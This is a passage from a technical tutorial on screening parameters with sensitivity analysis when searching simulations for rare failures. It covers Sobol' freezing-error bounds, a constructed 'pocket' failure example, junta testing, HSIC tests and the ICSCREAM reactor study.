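where the average runs over the whole box. An error of 0 means that the reduced simulation is right almost everywhere, and an error of 1 is as bad as replacing every score with the mean. Let Tᵥ be the total index of the dropped group, that is, the share of all terms that involve at least one dropped parameter. Sobol', Tarantola and colleagues (2007), in *Estimating the approximation error when fixing unessential factors in global sensitivity analysis*, proved two facts:

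- δ(v₀) ≥ Tᵥ for every choice of v₀.
- If v₀ is random and uniform, δ(v₀) averages exactly 2Tᵥ.

The proof is short. Let a(u) be the average score over v for given u, and let h(u, v) be the remainder, so that g = a + h. The remainder collects the terms that involve dropped parameters. Its variance is therefore TᵥD, and it averages to zero over v for any given u. The error is h(u, v) − h(u, v₀), since a(u) cancels. Squaring it produces two squares and the product −2h(u, v)h(u, v₀), and the product averages to zero over v. This leaves

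δ(v₀) = Tᵥ + E[h(u, v₀)²] / D.

The last term cannot be negative, which gives the lower bound. If v₀ is random, the mean of that term is also Tᵥ, which gives the factor of two.

The average error also limits how often a random v₀ gives a large error. For any ε between 0 and 1, the error is below (1 + 1/ε)Tᵥ with probability at least 1 − ε. It is therefore below 3Tᵥ at least half the time, but a tester who wants 95 percent confidence has to allow for an error of up to 21Tᵥ.

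Sobol' and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the g-function, a standard test case:

g(x) = Π (|4xᵢ − 2| + aᵢ) / (1 + aᵢ).

A parameter with aᵢ = 0 is important, and its influence shrinks as aᵢ grows. With eight parameters and a = (0, 1, 4.5, 9, 99, 99, 99, 99), they obtained:

| What the tester freezes | Total index | Average error δ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameter 4 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Parameter 8 | 0.000105 | 0.00021 |
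| Parameters 4 to 8 together | 0.011 | 0.022 |

Freezing parameter 4 causes an average squared error of 2 percent of the score's variance, and freezing four more parameters with it raises that only to 2.2 percent. A squared error of 2 percent means the score is typically off by the square root of that, about 14 percent of a standard deviation.

When the parameters are independent, a group's total index is at most the sum of its members' total indices. The sum stayed small in this example because four of the five indices were tiny. If a tester drops 16 of 18 parameters and each dropped parameter has a total index of 0.009, the group's index could be as high as 0.144 and the average error almost 29 percent of the variance.

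### Where to freeze a parameter

The factor of two is an average over all the values at which the parameter could be frozen, but a tester freezes it at only one. In the g-function example, the error from freezing parameter 4 ranges from about 0.01, at a quarter and three quarters of the range, to about 0.04, at the two ends and in the middle. A tester who picks the midpoint as a neutral default therefore gets the largest error, which is four times the total index.

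Wang, Guillaume and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the predictive impact of factor fixing with an adaptive uncertainty-based approach*, also found that the error depends on the values at which parameters are frozen. They froze the six least influential of 21 parameters in a g-function and measured the mean absolute error relative to the mean output. The error was under 2 percent with all six frozen at 0.25, but could reach 7.4 percent with all six at 0 or 0.5.

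They also give a small example in which the score is (½x₁ + x₂)², with both parameters between 0 and 1. Freezing x₁ at 0.5 barely changes the mean, from 0.67 to 0.64, but the score can no longer fall below 0.0625. If the requirement were a score of at least 0.05, 5 percent of the full parameter space would fail, but even a perfect search with x₁ frozen would find no failures. The total index of x₁ is about 0.22, so a careful tester would keep it, but someone who checked only the mean might freeze it.

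### From squared error to missed failures

The theorem needs only a finite variance, so it holds for the failure indicator I as well as for the score. If the failure probability is p, the indicator has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The squared difference between I(u, v) and I(u, v₀) is 1 where freezing changes the verdict and 0 everywhere else. The average squared error is therefore the volume of scenarios with a changed verdict, as a fraction of the box. Call this volume M(v₀), and let T now be the total index of the dropped group for the failure indicator. Then

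M(v₀) ≥ T·p(1 − p) for every v₀, and M(v₀) averages 2T·p(1 − p).

Averaged over random frozen values, half of the mislabeled volume is failures that the reduced map labels as successes, and the other half is successes labeled as failures. The missed failures therefore have an average volume of T·p(1 − p), which is a fraction T(1 − p) of the total failure volume. When failures are rare, this fraction is almost exactly T. For example, with p = 1 percent and T = 0.01, freezing the parameter misses on average about 1 percent of the failure volume, or 0.01 percent of the box.

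This figure limits the volume of the map's errors, but not where they lie. The wrong verdicts may all lie in a thin strip along the border of a failure region that the tester has already found, which would do little harm, or they may make up an entire separate failure region that the tester never sees. In 18 dimensions, a region that covers half the range of every parameter fills only about four millionths of the box, so 0.01 percent of the box has room for about 25 such regions.

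The theorem can still limit the chance of missing a large region. The probability that a random v₀ leads to a missed volume of s or more is at most T·p(1 − p)/s. In the example, a perfect map of the reduced space has at least a 90 percent chance of missing no region that fills more than 0.1 percent of the box. Ruling out regions a tenth of that size with the same confidence would require an index ten times smaller. An index above zero cannot rule out missed regions of every size, and by the lower bound it means that the map is wrong somewhere, whatever the frozen values are.

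A finite number of runs cannot show that the index is zero. Suppose the tester redraws the dropped parameters in 1,000 random scenarios and the verdict never changes. The tester can then say with 95 percent confidence that the average of M(v₀) is below 0.3 percent of the box. If 1 percent of the box fails, a search with those parameters frozen could still miss up to 15 percent of the failure volume on average.

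The analysis above uses the index of the failure indicator, but screening studies usually report the index of the score, which gives a much weaker guarantee. Freezing a parameter can change whether a scenario counts as a failure only if it moves the score by at least the score's distance from the requirement. For any margin t, M(v₀) is therefore at most the volume of scenarios with scores within t of the requirement, plus δ(v₀)D/t². Suppose the clearance has a standard deviation of 10 metres and δ is 0.02, the average error for an index of 0.01. With t = 5 metres, the second term alone is 8 percent of the box, which is eight times the whole failure volume if p is 1 percent. An index of 0.01 for the score therefore does not rule out missing every failure. Wang and colleagues also advise against using variance to measure error when the concern is rare extreme outcomes, and suggest measures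 such as the probability of failure.

### A cheaper bound from derivatives

Some simulators return the slope of the score as well as the score, and slopes give an upper bound on the total index. Let νᵢ be the mean over the box of the squared derivative, (∂g/∂xᵢ)². Sobol' and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, proved that

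Tᵢ ≤ νᵢ / (π²D).

The proof takes the sum of all terms that involve xᵢ. Along any line on which only xᵢ varies, this sum has mean zero. By a classical inequality, a function with mean zero on the interval from 0 to 1 has a mean square of at most 1/π² times the mean square of its derivative. Averaging over all such lines gives the bound.

For the tide score, the derivative with respect to depth is 3 everywhere, so ν = 9 and the bound is 0.36, compared with a true index of 0.30. For the obstacle, the bound is 0.86 and the true index is 0.70. The bound can be much looser, and for the g-function it is almost five times the true index. In another example from Sobol' and Kucherenko, two parameters have the same total index of 0.289 but bounds of 0.354 and 0.938. A small ν is therefore a good reason to drop a parameter, but a parameter with a large ν may still have little effect.

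The result also gives some theoretical support to the Morris method. As the steps shrink, μ* approaches the mean absolute slope. If the absolute slope never exceeds C, νᵢ is at most C times that mean, so a small μ* implies a small total index. This argument requires a known bound on the slope and very short steps, but the usual Morris step covers two thirds of the range.

The constant π² applies to uniform inputs. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) develops constants for other distributions, and *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) notes that heavy-tailed distributions may not satisfy an inequality of this kind.

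More seriously for failure searches, the bound requires a derivative with a finite mean square, which a function with a jump does not have. Suppose the system fails exactly when x₁ is below 0.5. The failure indicator is flat on both sides of 0.5, so every sampled slope is zero, and so is the estimated ν. But the true total index of x₁ is 1, because x₁ alone determines whether the system fails.

Smoothing the jump makes the theorem apply again, but this doesn't help the tester. If the indicator falls from 1 to 0 over a width w, its slope there is −1/w and ν is 1/w. For w = 0.0001, ν is 10,000 and the bound is about 4,000, which is useless for an index that can't exceed 1. There is also a 90 percent chance that 1,000 random scenarios all miss the slope, which makes the estimate of ν zero again. The same can happen with a score that looks continuous, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle,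 if a tiny change in the scenario makes the vehicle pass a barrier on the other side.

### Choosing a cut-off

Wang and colleagues list 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 as cut-offs that published studies have used for the total index. The theorem shows what each would mean for a parameter, or a whole group, whose index is exactly at the cut-off:

| Total index | Average squared error, share of variance | Typical error, in standard deviations | Average share of failure volume missed, if the index is for the failure indicator and failures are rare |
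| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.14 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.45 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.63 | 20% |

A cut-off of 0.1 or 0.2 may be reasonable for a rough forecast, but it is hard to justify when the purpose is to find every failure region. Even 0.01 can be too high if the tester applies it to one parameter at a time. Wang and colleagues set an error limit of 6 percent for the 21-parameter g-function. They found that a cut-off of 0.01 would freeze ten parameters and cause an error of 7.7 percent, even with each parameter frozen at 0.25, the most favourable value.

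They recommend measuring the error directly instead. The tester ranks the parameters, freezes the least influential group at their intended values, reruns a sample of scenarios and compares the outputs. If the error is acceptable, the tester freezes the next group too. The Morris method identified nine parameters as safe to freeze after 1,760 runs, while Sobol indices needed 18,400 runs to identify the same nine. A tester searching for failures could compare pass/fail verdicts in the same way, although 1,000 scenarios would again leave 0.3 percent of the box in doubt.

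Testers can also base the cut-off on the noise in the estimates. They add a dummy parameter that the simulation ignores, estimate its index along with the others, and drop every parameter whose confidence interval overlaps the dummy's. But with the squared-difference formula and a deterministic simulation, the dummy's estimated index is always exactly zero, so it doesn't show how noisy the other estimates are.

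Portone and colleagues need a noise threshold because their neural-network models have more than 10,000 inputs. True first-order indices sum to at most 1, but in one of their examples, with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 samples, noise alone made the estimates sum to far more than 1. Because true indices can't be negative, Portone and colleagues use the spread of the negative estimates to measure the noise, and discard every index estimated at less than four times that spread.

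Such rules identify parameters whose influence the study could not detect, but these parameters may still have some influence. The noise falls as the sample grows, so a tester who makes fewer runs drops more parameters. For a completeness claim, a tester with less evidence should instead keep more parameters.

### When parameters depend on one another

The variance split and the factor of two both assume independent parameters, but real conditions are often dependent. Strong wind usually comes with high waves, and cars in the same traffic tend to drive at similar speeds. *An Approximation Theoretic Perspective of Sobol' Indices with Dependent Variables* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) shows that the shares of variance can be negative when parameters are dependent. For the sum of two normal variables with correlation ρ, the interaction's share is −ρ.

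They reinterpret the total index as the smallest squared error that any approximation without the dropped parameters can achieve. The lower bound δ ≥ T still holds because freezing is one such approximation, but the factor of two does not. They conclude that a tight upper bound is difficult to obtain without assumptions about how the function behaves on sets of small probability, which is where rare failures lie.

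When parameters are correlated, their individual total indices also no longer reliably indicate the total index of the group. In one of Hart and Gremaud's examples, a weighted sum of five correlated variables, two variables have total indices of 0.0087 and 0.0196, but their joint index is 0.4228. Each is nearly redundant only as long as the other variables are kept. With a cut-off of 0.1, a tester would drop both and lose at least 42 percent of the variance. Dependence can also help if the tester sets each dropped parameter to its expected value given the kept ones instead of to a constant.

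Even for independent parameters, the indices depend on the ranges and distributions that the tester assumes. If the water depth in the tide example varied over only half its range, its total index would fall from 0.30 to 0.095, below a cut-off of 0.1. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) measures how much the total index changes when the input distribution changes.

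A completeness claim covers every scenario in the box, however rarely it occurs in practice. A tester making such a claim can therefore draw the parameters independently and uniformly for the screening study, even if they are correlated in the real world. This works only if the simulation can run every combination of parameter values. If some combinations are impossible, such as two obstacles in the same place, the remaining scenarios don't form a box, and the parameters are no longer independent.

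## Failures that depend on several parameters in a small region

A parameter can have almost no influence on the average score and still determine whether the system ever fails. An invented example with four parameters shows how. It is simple enough that every sensitivity index and detection probability can be calculated exactly.

### A pocket of failures

Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The score is

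g = x₄ − 1 if x₁, x₂ and x₃ all lie between 0.40 and 0.45, and g = x₄ otherwise.

The system fails when g is below 0. For the underwater vehicle, x₁ might be the start time, x₂ and x₃ the position of an obstacle, and x₄ the width of a channel. A wider channel gives more clearance, but if the obstacle is in one particular spot at one particular state of the tide, the vehicle hits it whatever the channel's width.

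The failure set is a pocket with a side of 0.05 in three of the four dimensions, so its volume is 0.05³ = 1.25 × 10⁻⁴, or one scenario in 8,000. The fourth parameter affects the score in every scenario but doesn't change whether the scenario fails, except at x₄ = 1, where the score inside the pocket is exactly 0.

| | Score: first-order index | Score: total index | Failure indicator: first-order index | Failure indicator: total index |
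| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₄ | 0.9985 | 0.9985 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ and x₃, each | 0.000004 | 0.0014 | 0.0024 | 0.95 |

x₄ contributes 1/12, or 0.08333, to the score's variance, and the pocket, which is independent of x₄, adds only 0.000125. The total index of x₁ is the average variance that remains when the other parameters are fixed, divided by the total variance. If x₂ or x₃ is outside its interval, x₁ has no effect. Both are inside with probability 0.0025, and the score then drops by 1 for 5 percent of the values of x₁, which gives a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The average remaining variance is therefore 0.0025 × 0.0475 ≈ 0.00012, which is 0.0014 of the total.

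A cut-off of 0.01, the strictest published value in the previous section, therefore keeps the only parameter that is irrelevant to failure and drops the three that cause it. If the tester freezes those three at 0.5, the reduced space contains no failures, and even a perfect search would lead the tester to conclude that the system is safe.

Freezing x₁ alone at 0.5 has the same result. The reduced simulation misclassifies only 0.0125 percent of scenarios, but those scenarios are all of the failures. The score's average squared error is 0.15 percent of its variance, so the freezing theorem holds, but it does not show that the failures were missed.

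Freezing x₁ at a value inside the pocket gives worse results on both measures than freezing it outside. With x₁ at 0.42, the system fails in the reduced space whenever x₂ and x₃ are in their intervals. The map then misses no failures, but it wrongly labels another 0.24 percent of the box as failing. The misclassified share of the box is 19 times as large as with x₁ at 0.5, and so is the squared error of the score. A tester who chose the frozen value by comparing overall error rates would choose 0.5.

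Woods and Lewis say that practitioners often care more about detecting every active parameter than about avoiding false alarms, because nobody investigates a parameter that screening has missed. Here a false alarm would add only one dimension to the search, but if screening drops the active parameter, the search finds none of the failures.

### Why the failure indicator has two very different indices

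For the failure indicator, x₁ has a first-order index of 0.0024 and a total index of 0.95. The first-order index is low because knowing x₁ alone hardly helps predict whether the system fails. The chance of failure is one in 400 if x₁ is inside its interval and zero if it is outside.

The total index is high because failures occur only when x₂ and x₃ are both inside their intervals, and in those few scenarios x₁ alone determines whether the system fails. The three parameters acting alone account for 0.7 percent of the indicator's variance, the three pairwise interactions for 13.5 percent, and the three-way interaction for 85.7 percent.

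A wide gap between first-order and total indices is normal for rare failures and does not by itself indicate a hidden pocket of failures. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, 2012) estimates both indices for the failure indicator of several functions. For a smooth function of three inputs that fails in 0.6 percent of scenarios, the first-order indices were between 0.01 and 0.07, and the total indices between 0.68 and 0.93. Even for a plain weighted sum that fails 1.4 percent of the time, the most important input had a first-order index of 0.26 and a total index of 0.94.

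Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, found the same pattern for the sum of three normally distributed inputs. The three-way interaction grows as they move the failure threshold into the tail of the distribution. The sum contains no interactions, but all three inputs usually have to contribute to produce an extreme total.

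In the pocket example, screening on the total index of the failure indicator would correctly keep x₁, x₂ and x₃ and drop x₄. But the tester has to estimate that index from runs, and almost none of them land in the pocket.

### The chance of noticing the pocket

The intervals of x₁, x₂ and x₃ fall between the values on the usual four-level Morris grid, so every elementary effect of these parameters is zero.

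An eight-level grid happens to include a value inside the pocket, 3/7 (about 0.429). A step in x₁ then shows an effect with probability 1/256, and 50 trajectories detect x₁ with probability 18 percent. If the pocket were between 0.44 and 0.49 in each parameter, the eight-level grid would miss it too.

Now suppose that the two values of x₁ in each step are random, as are all the other parameters. A step shows an effect only if x₂ and x₃ are both in their intervals and exactly one of the two values of x₁ is. The probability is

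0.05² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.00024.

Over 50 trajectories, the chance of seeing any effect of x₁ is 1.2 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 12,600 trajectories, or 63,000 runs.

Sobol indices have the same problem. The squared-difference formula also compares runs in which only x₁ is redrawn, so each pair shows a change with the same probability. With 1,000 pairs, the estimated index of x₁ is exactly zero 79 percent of the time. If one pair showed a change, the estimate would be about 0.006, still below the cut-off, but the tester would then have a failing run in the data and should look at it.

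Scoring failures more harshly helps only partly. If the score fell by 10 instead of 1 in the pocket, the true total index of x₁ would be 0.12, well above the cut-off. But the estimate would still be zero 79 percent of the time, because a larger penalty does not put more runs in the pocket.

Plain random sampling does better than either screening method. After n independent runs, the chance of missing the pocket is (1 − 1.25 × 10⁻⁴)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent at about 24,000 runs. At one second per run, this takes under seven hours.

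No method can do much better without further knowledge of the system. Dividing each of the three ranges into 20 equal intervals gives 8,000 cells the size of the pocket. If the pocket fills one of these cells, chosen at random, every run outside it scores the same as it would for a system without a pocket, so earlier scores don't indicate which unchecked cell contains the pocket. Each run checks one cell, so the chance of having found the pocket after m runs is at most m/8,000, and a 95 percent chance takes at least 7,600 runs. This limit also applies to adaptive boundary mapping.

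### Other sizes and numbers of parameters

Suppose that a failure requires k parameters each to lie in an interval of length s, and that the score is otherwise the same as before. Then:

- the pocket has volume sᵏ
- each of the k parameters has a first-order index of sᵏ⁻¹(1 − s)/(1 − sᵏ) for the failure indicator
- its total index for the failure indicator is (1 − s)/(1 − sᵏ)
- a random step in one of them shows an effect with probability 2sᵏ(1 − s)
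- about 3/sᵏ random runs give a 95 percent chance of at least one failure, if the pocket is small

For s = 0.05 this gives:

| Parameters needed (k) | Total index for the score | First-order index for the failure indicator | Total index for the failure indicator | Chance that a random step shows an effect | Random runs for a 95% chance of one failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 | 0.095 | 59 |
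| 2 | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.95 | 0.0048 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.0024 | 0.95 | 0.00024 | 24,000 |
| 4 | 0.00007 | 0.00012 | 0.95 | 0.000012 | 480,000 |

With exact indices, a cut-off of 0.01 would keep the parameters that the failure depends on if there were one or two of them, and drop them if there were three or more. For k = 3, the parameters would pass the cut-off only if the pocket were almost twice as wide, with a side of nearly 0.1.

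Each additional parameter that the failure depends on multiplies the number of random runs needed by 1/s, and halving the side multiplies it by 2ᵏ. A region can also be small because the failure depends on many parameters, even if each has a wide range of failing values. If a failure requires 13 parameters each to be in a particular half of its range, its region has a volume of 0.5¹³, almost exactly the same as the pocket's.

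### What junta testing guarantees

Computer scientists have studied a closely related problem called junta testing. A function is a k-junta if it depends on at most k of its inputs, and junta testing tries to decide whether an unknown function is a k-junta by evaluating it at a small number of points. A tester who drops all but k scenario parameters assumes that the failure indicator is a k-junta.

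Blais (2009), in *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally*, gave an algorithm that solves a relaxed version of the problem. A function is ε-far from being a k-junta if every k-junta gives a different result in at least a fraction ε of scenarios. The algorithm always accepts a true k-junta, and it rejects a function that is ε-far with probability at least 2/3. With a modest number of parameters, it amounts to the following steps:

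1. Draw two random scenarios, x and y.
2. Build a third scenario that takes the parameters already found to matter from x and all the others from y.
3. If x and the third scenario give different results, at least one of the changed parameters matters. Find one by changing half of them at a time, which takes about five more runs with 18 parameters.
4. Repeat for 12(k + 1)/ε rounds, and reject if more than k parameters turn out to matter.

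The number of runs grows in proportion to k/ε + k log k. It does not depend on the total number of parameters, so a function with 18,000 inputs needs no more runs than one with 18 (the full algorithm first sorts the inputs into random groups). The guarantee holds for any function whose inputs and outputs take finitely many values, under any distribution in which the inputs are independent.

The analysis relies on the influence of a set of parameters, which Blais defines as the chance that redrawing them changes the result. For x₁ and the failure indicator, the influence is the 0.00024 calculated above. Freezing x₁ at a random value mislabels the same volume on average.

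In the pocket example, the guarantee depends on ε. A function that predicts no failure in any scenario depends on no parameters and is right in all but 0.0125 percent of scenarios, so the true failure indicator is 0.000125-close to depending on nothing. Blais's encyclopedia entry *Testing Juntas* points out that the algorithm may give either answer when a function is close to a k-junta without being one. With ε = 0.01 and k = 1, the algorithm needs about 4,800 runs, and it may then report that at most one parameter matters without violating its guarantee. Guaranteeing that it rejects this claim with probability 2/3 requires setting ε to 0.000125, which takes about 384,000 runs. The constants in the proof are generous, so far fewer runs would suffice in practice, but the m/8,000 limit still applies.

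That limit is also why no finite number of runs can show that an index is exactly zero. Whatever runs the tester has made, a smaller pocket of failures could fit between them, and a system with that pocket would have returned the same results. Sampling can therefore show only that the verdict is nearly independent of the dropped parameters, and halving the share of scenarios left in doubt takes twice as many runs.

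The same is true of real-valued scores. In *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals*, Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) proved that testing whether a function is a k-junta takes at least on the order of k or 1/ε runs, whichever is larger. They measure distance by the average absolute difference between two functions, and they have to assume that the function is bounded because an unbounded one could, much like the pocket, take huge values in a tiny region. Such a function can be very far from any k-junta by this measure, but no bounded number of runs can reliably find the region. Similarly, if the pocket subtracted 1,000, the score would differ from x₄ by 0.125 on average, and finding the pocket would still take 24,000 random runs.

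A tester who already has examples of failures needs far fewer runs. *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2025) studies functions that are rarely 1, which the usual definition of error treats as nearly constant. It measures error relative to the size of the set where the function is 1, and lets the algorithm draw random members of that set as well as evaluate the function. The number of runs and samples is then again roughly proportional to k/ε, however rare the 1s are. The theorem covers yes/no inputs, but the pocket shows why the method works. Redrawing x₁ in any failing scenario ends the failure with probability 0.95. Redrawing each of the four parameters twice takes eight runs and identifies all three causes with a probability of over 99 percent.

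The theorem assumes that the known failures are a random sample of all failures, but a tester's recorded failures usually come from the regions that earlier searches happened to find. If a second region depended on three other parameters, failures from the first would provide no information about it.

### When the system is smooth or monotone

One objection is that the pocket is contrived, since physical systems rarely change abruptly in one small part of the parameter space. Some evidence supports this. Woods and Lewis describe the principle of effect hierarchy, that main effects and two-parameter interactions are more likely to be important than interactions of three or more parameters, and they report substantial support for it from physical experiments. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* also says that screening needs only a few runs because it makes realistic hypotheses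 about the complexity of the model. Whether the objection holds depends on which hypotheses would rule out a pocket and whether they are true of the system under test.

**Smoothness** helps if the score changes slowly enough. Suppose the drop of 1 fades out linearly over a distance of 0.2 around the pocket, measured along whichever of the three parameters is furthest outside its interval. The pocket then affects the score in 9 percent of scenarios. Each of the three parameters' total indices rises from 0.0014 to 0.076, so a cut-off of 0.01 keeps them all. Even the four-level Morris grid now has an 80 percent chance of detecting x₁ in 50 trajectories. The failure region also grows, from 0.0125 percent of the box to 2.6 percent, because a narrow channel now leads to failure near the pocket too.

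If the drop fades out over 0.01 instead, the score is still continuous, but the total indices are only 0.002, so the cut-off removes all three parameters again. Assuming that the score is smooth is therefore not enough. The tester needs a limit on how steeply the score can change, and has to justify it from knowledge of the system, because a few hundred runs would probably miss the steep part. Such a limit is hard to justify for autonomous vehicles because their software chooses between distinct routes. In Mullins's tests, two nearly identical layouts led to opposite results.

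The smooth test function of Lemaître and colleagues has three inputs and six separate failure regions. Freezing the second input removes every failure for almost half of the values in its range. But ordinary screening would keep all three inputs, because their total sensitivity indices for the function's score are 0.56, 0.44 and 0.24.

Monotonicity does not make the indices larger. Suppose the pocket were in a corner, with failure whenever x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all above 0.95. The score would then never rise as any of these three increased, but every index in the first table would stay the same, and a tester who froze the three at 0.5 would again miss every failure.

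If the score is monotonic in the dropped parameters, the tester can freeze each one at the end of its range that gives the lower score. Every scenario that fails in the full space then also fails in the reduced space with the same values of the kept parameters, although the map may show too many failures. In the corner example, a tester who freezes x₁, x₂ and x₃ at 1 finds the failure in the first run.

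Lemaître and colleagues also study a flood model in which this would work. Whether the river overflows its dyke depends on the flow rate, the friction of the riverbed, and the height of the bed upstream and downstream, and the probability of overflow is about 0.0009. The two heights have little influence. A higher bed downstream always makes flooding more likely, and a higher bed upstream always makes it less likely. An analyst can therefore drop both heights without missing any floods by freezing the downstream one at its maximum of 51 metres and the upstream one at its minimum of 54.

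A tester who knows that the score is monotone in each dropped parameter, but not in which direction, can run one search for each combination of those parameters' low and high ends. This takes eight searches for three dropped parameters and 65,536 for sixteen.

For the underwater mission, the assumption fails for the 14 parameters that set the positions of obstacles and zones. As an obstacle moves north across the vehicle's route, the clearance shrinks and then grows. The worst position may therefore be anywhere in the range, and it shifts whenever another parameter changes the route.

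## Measuring influence on failure instead of average performance

In the pocket example, screening on the score kept the one parameter irrelevant to failure and dropped the three that cause it. To avoid this problem, some statisticians rank parameters by their influence on failure. This works well once the tester has a good sample of failures, but it helps much less with failure regions that nobody has found yet.

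### Target and conditional sensitivity

Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, distinguish two kinds of influence. Target sensitivity is a parameter's influence on whether the output falls in a critical range, such as scores below the requirement. Conditional sensitivity is its influence on the output within that range. They warn that the two can differ widely. In the pocket example, whether the system fails depends on x₁, x₂ and x₃, but the score among failures is x₄ − 1. A tester who screened on conditional sensitivity would therefore keep only x₄ and could again miss every failure.

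Target sensitivity dates to at least 1980. That year, Spear and Hornberger, who worked on environmental models, sorted runs by whether the output was critical and compared each parameter's distribution in the two groups. According to Raguet and Marrel, Spear and Hornberger already noted that critical runs may be rare and that parameters that act in combination are hard to study this way. Both difficulties also affect the newer methods.

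### Three transformations of the score

Spagnol and colleagues transform the output first and then apply sensitivity analysis to the result. They work on optimisation, where the scenarios of interest are the best designs, but the same transformations apply to failures:

| Transformation | Output that the tester analyses | What the indices measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero thresholding | The score where the system fails, 0 elsewhere | A mixture of whether it fails and how badly |
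| Conditional thresholding | The score in failing scenarios only | Mainly how badly it fails |
| Indicator thresholding | 1 where the system fails, 0 elsewhere | Whether it fails |

The 0 in zero thresholding is arbitrary, and another constant would give different indices. Conditional thresholding can change a ranking in unexpected ways. For example, if the score is x₁ + 2x₂ and both parameters lie between −10 and 10, x₂ accounts for four fifths of the variance. But among the lowest quarter of scores, the two parameters have equal first-order indices, because x₂ covers only half as wide a range there as x₁. Spagnol and colleagues prefer the indicator, which also stays the same if the tester rescales the score, for example by taking its logarithm.

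Their main example is the two-parameter Dixon–Price function,

f = (x₁ − 1)² + 2(2x₂² − x₁)²,

with both parameters between −10 and 10 and low values as the goal. The first-order index of x₁ is about 0.005. Even its total index is only about 0.009, so a cut-off of 0.01 would drop it. But if an engineer freezes x₁ at its mean of 0, the function becomes 1 + 8x₂⁴ and can never fall below 1. The true minimum is 0 and requires x₁ = 1. (The paper puts the optimum at (1, 1), but the formula as printed equals 2 there and reaches 0 at x₂ = ±0.71.)

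Spagnol and colleagues applied zero thresholding to successively smaller shares of the lowest values. As the share shrank, the first-order index of x₂ fell while its total index stayed the same, so the interaction between the two parameters accounted for more of the variance. Low values require x₁ to be close to 2x₂², so fixing only one parameter does not guarantee a low value.

Suppose the system in this example fails when f is below 0.5. Two separate failure regions together fill about 0.2 percent of the square, and both lie between x₁ = 0.29 and x₁ = 1.71, so a search with x₁ frozen at 0 misses them. The total sensitivity index of x₁ for the failure indicator is above 0.95, and a tester who knew this would not drop x₁.

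### A kernel measure of dependence

To measure influence on the indicator, Spagnol and colleagues use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a general measure of statistical dependence. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two values are. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2σ²)),

which equals 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. With this kind of kernel, the HSIC of a parameter and an output is zero exactly when the two are independent.

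For a pass/fail output, the formula is simple. Let p be the failure probability. Then, up to the choice of scale,

HSIC = p² × (A + B − 2C),

where A is the average similarity between the parameter's values in two random failing scenarios, B is the average for two random scenarios of any kind, and C is the average for one failing scenario and one of any kind. The expression in brackets is the squared distance between the parameter's distribution among failures and its overall distribution. In the pocket example with σ = 0.3, it is about 1.00 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.67 = 0.23 for x₁, whose failing values all lie within 5 percent of its range. For x₄ it is zero.

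An estimate from a finite sample is rarely exactly zero, so the tester needs a test of independence:

1. Compute the HSIC of the parameter and the output from the runs.
2. Shuffle the outputs among the runs, which breaks any link with the parameter, and compute the HSIC again. Repeat this many times.
3. Find the share of shuffles with an HSIC at least as large as the original. This share is the p-value.
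4. Keep the parameter if the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 5 or 10 percent.

When the output is pass/fail, the test can miss parameters that affect failure only in combination. A parameter is independent of the failure indicator whenever the chance of failure is the same at each of its values, which is also when its first-order index for the indicator is zero. In the two-by-two tide example with a requirement of 5, the system fails with the obstacle north on the ebb or south on the flood. Half of the failures have the obstacle in the north, as do half of all scenarios, so the obstacle's HSIC is exactly zero. The tide's HSIC is also zero, although the two parameters together decide every result, and more runs would not help the test detect either one. The tester could test pairs of parameters instead, but 18 parameters form 153 pairs and 816 triples.

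HSIC on the full score can detect more, because a parameter may change the spread of the scores without changing their average.

### ICSCREAM

*The ICSCREAM methodology* (Marrel, Iooss and Chabridon, 2021) uses these tests to look for dangerous conditions in simulated nuclear accidents. It studies two accidents in which a pressurized water reactor loses coolant, one with 96 uncertain inputs and the other with 97. Two inputs in the first study and ten in the second are scenario inputs, such as the size of the pipe break. The goal is to find the scenario input values that make very high fuel cladding temperatures most likely while the other inputs vary at random. Runs are "critical" if they are among the hottest 10 percent, which means above about 673 °C in the first study and 672 °C in the second.

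The procedure has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The analysts draw random values for all inputs and run the code, 889 times in the first study and 1,000 times in the second. They cannot add runs later.
2. **Screen.** They test each input for dependence with the temperature, and again for dependence with the critical indicator, and combine the two results. Inputs with a p-value below 5 percent count as primary, and those between 5 and 10 percent as secondary. Each study kept just over 20 primary inputs and about five to seven secondary ones.
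3. **Fit a model.** They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the temperature along with the uncertainty of the prediction. Primary inputs enter one at a time in order of p-value, and the scenario inputs enter even if they failed the tests. Secondary inputs get a cruder treatment, and the model represents the effect of all the others as random noise.
4. **Map the danger.** With the fitted model, they compute the probability of a critical temperature for each value of the scenario inputs.

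The models explained about 80 percent of the variance in temperature. Without screening, fitting a model to all 97 inputs often failed. In the first study, the most dangerous combination was a 3.57-inch break with the pumps stopping after about 908 seconds, which gave a 55 percent chance of a critical temperature. Both values are well inside their ranges, so checking only the extremes would have missed this combination. In the second study, the tests detected no influence for eight of the ten scenario inputs.

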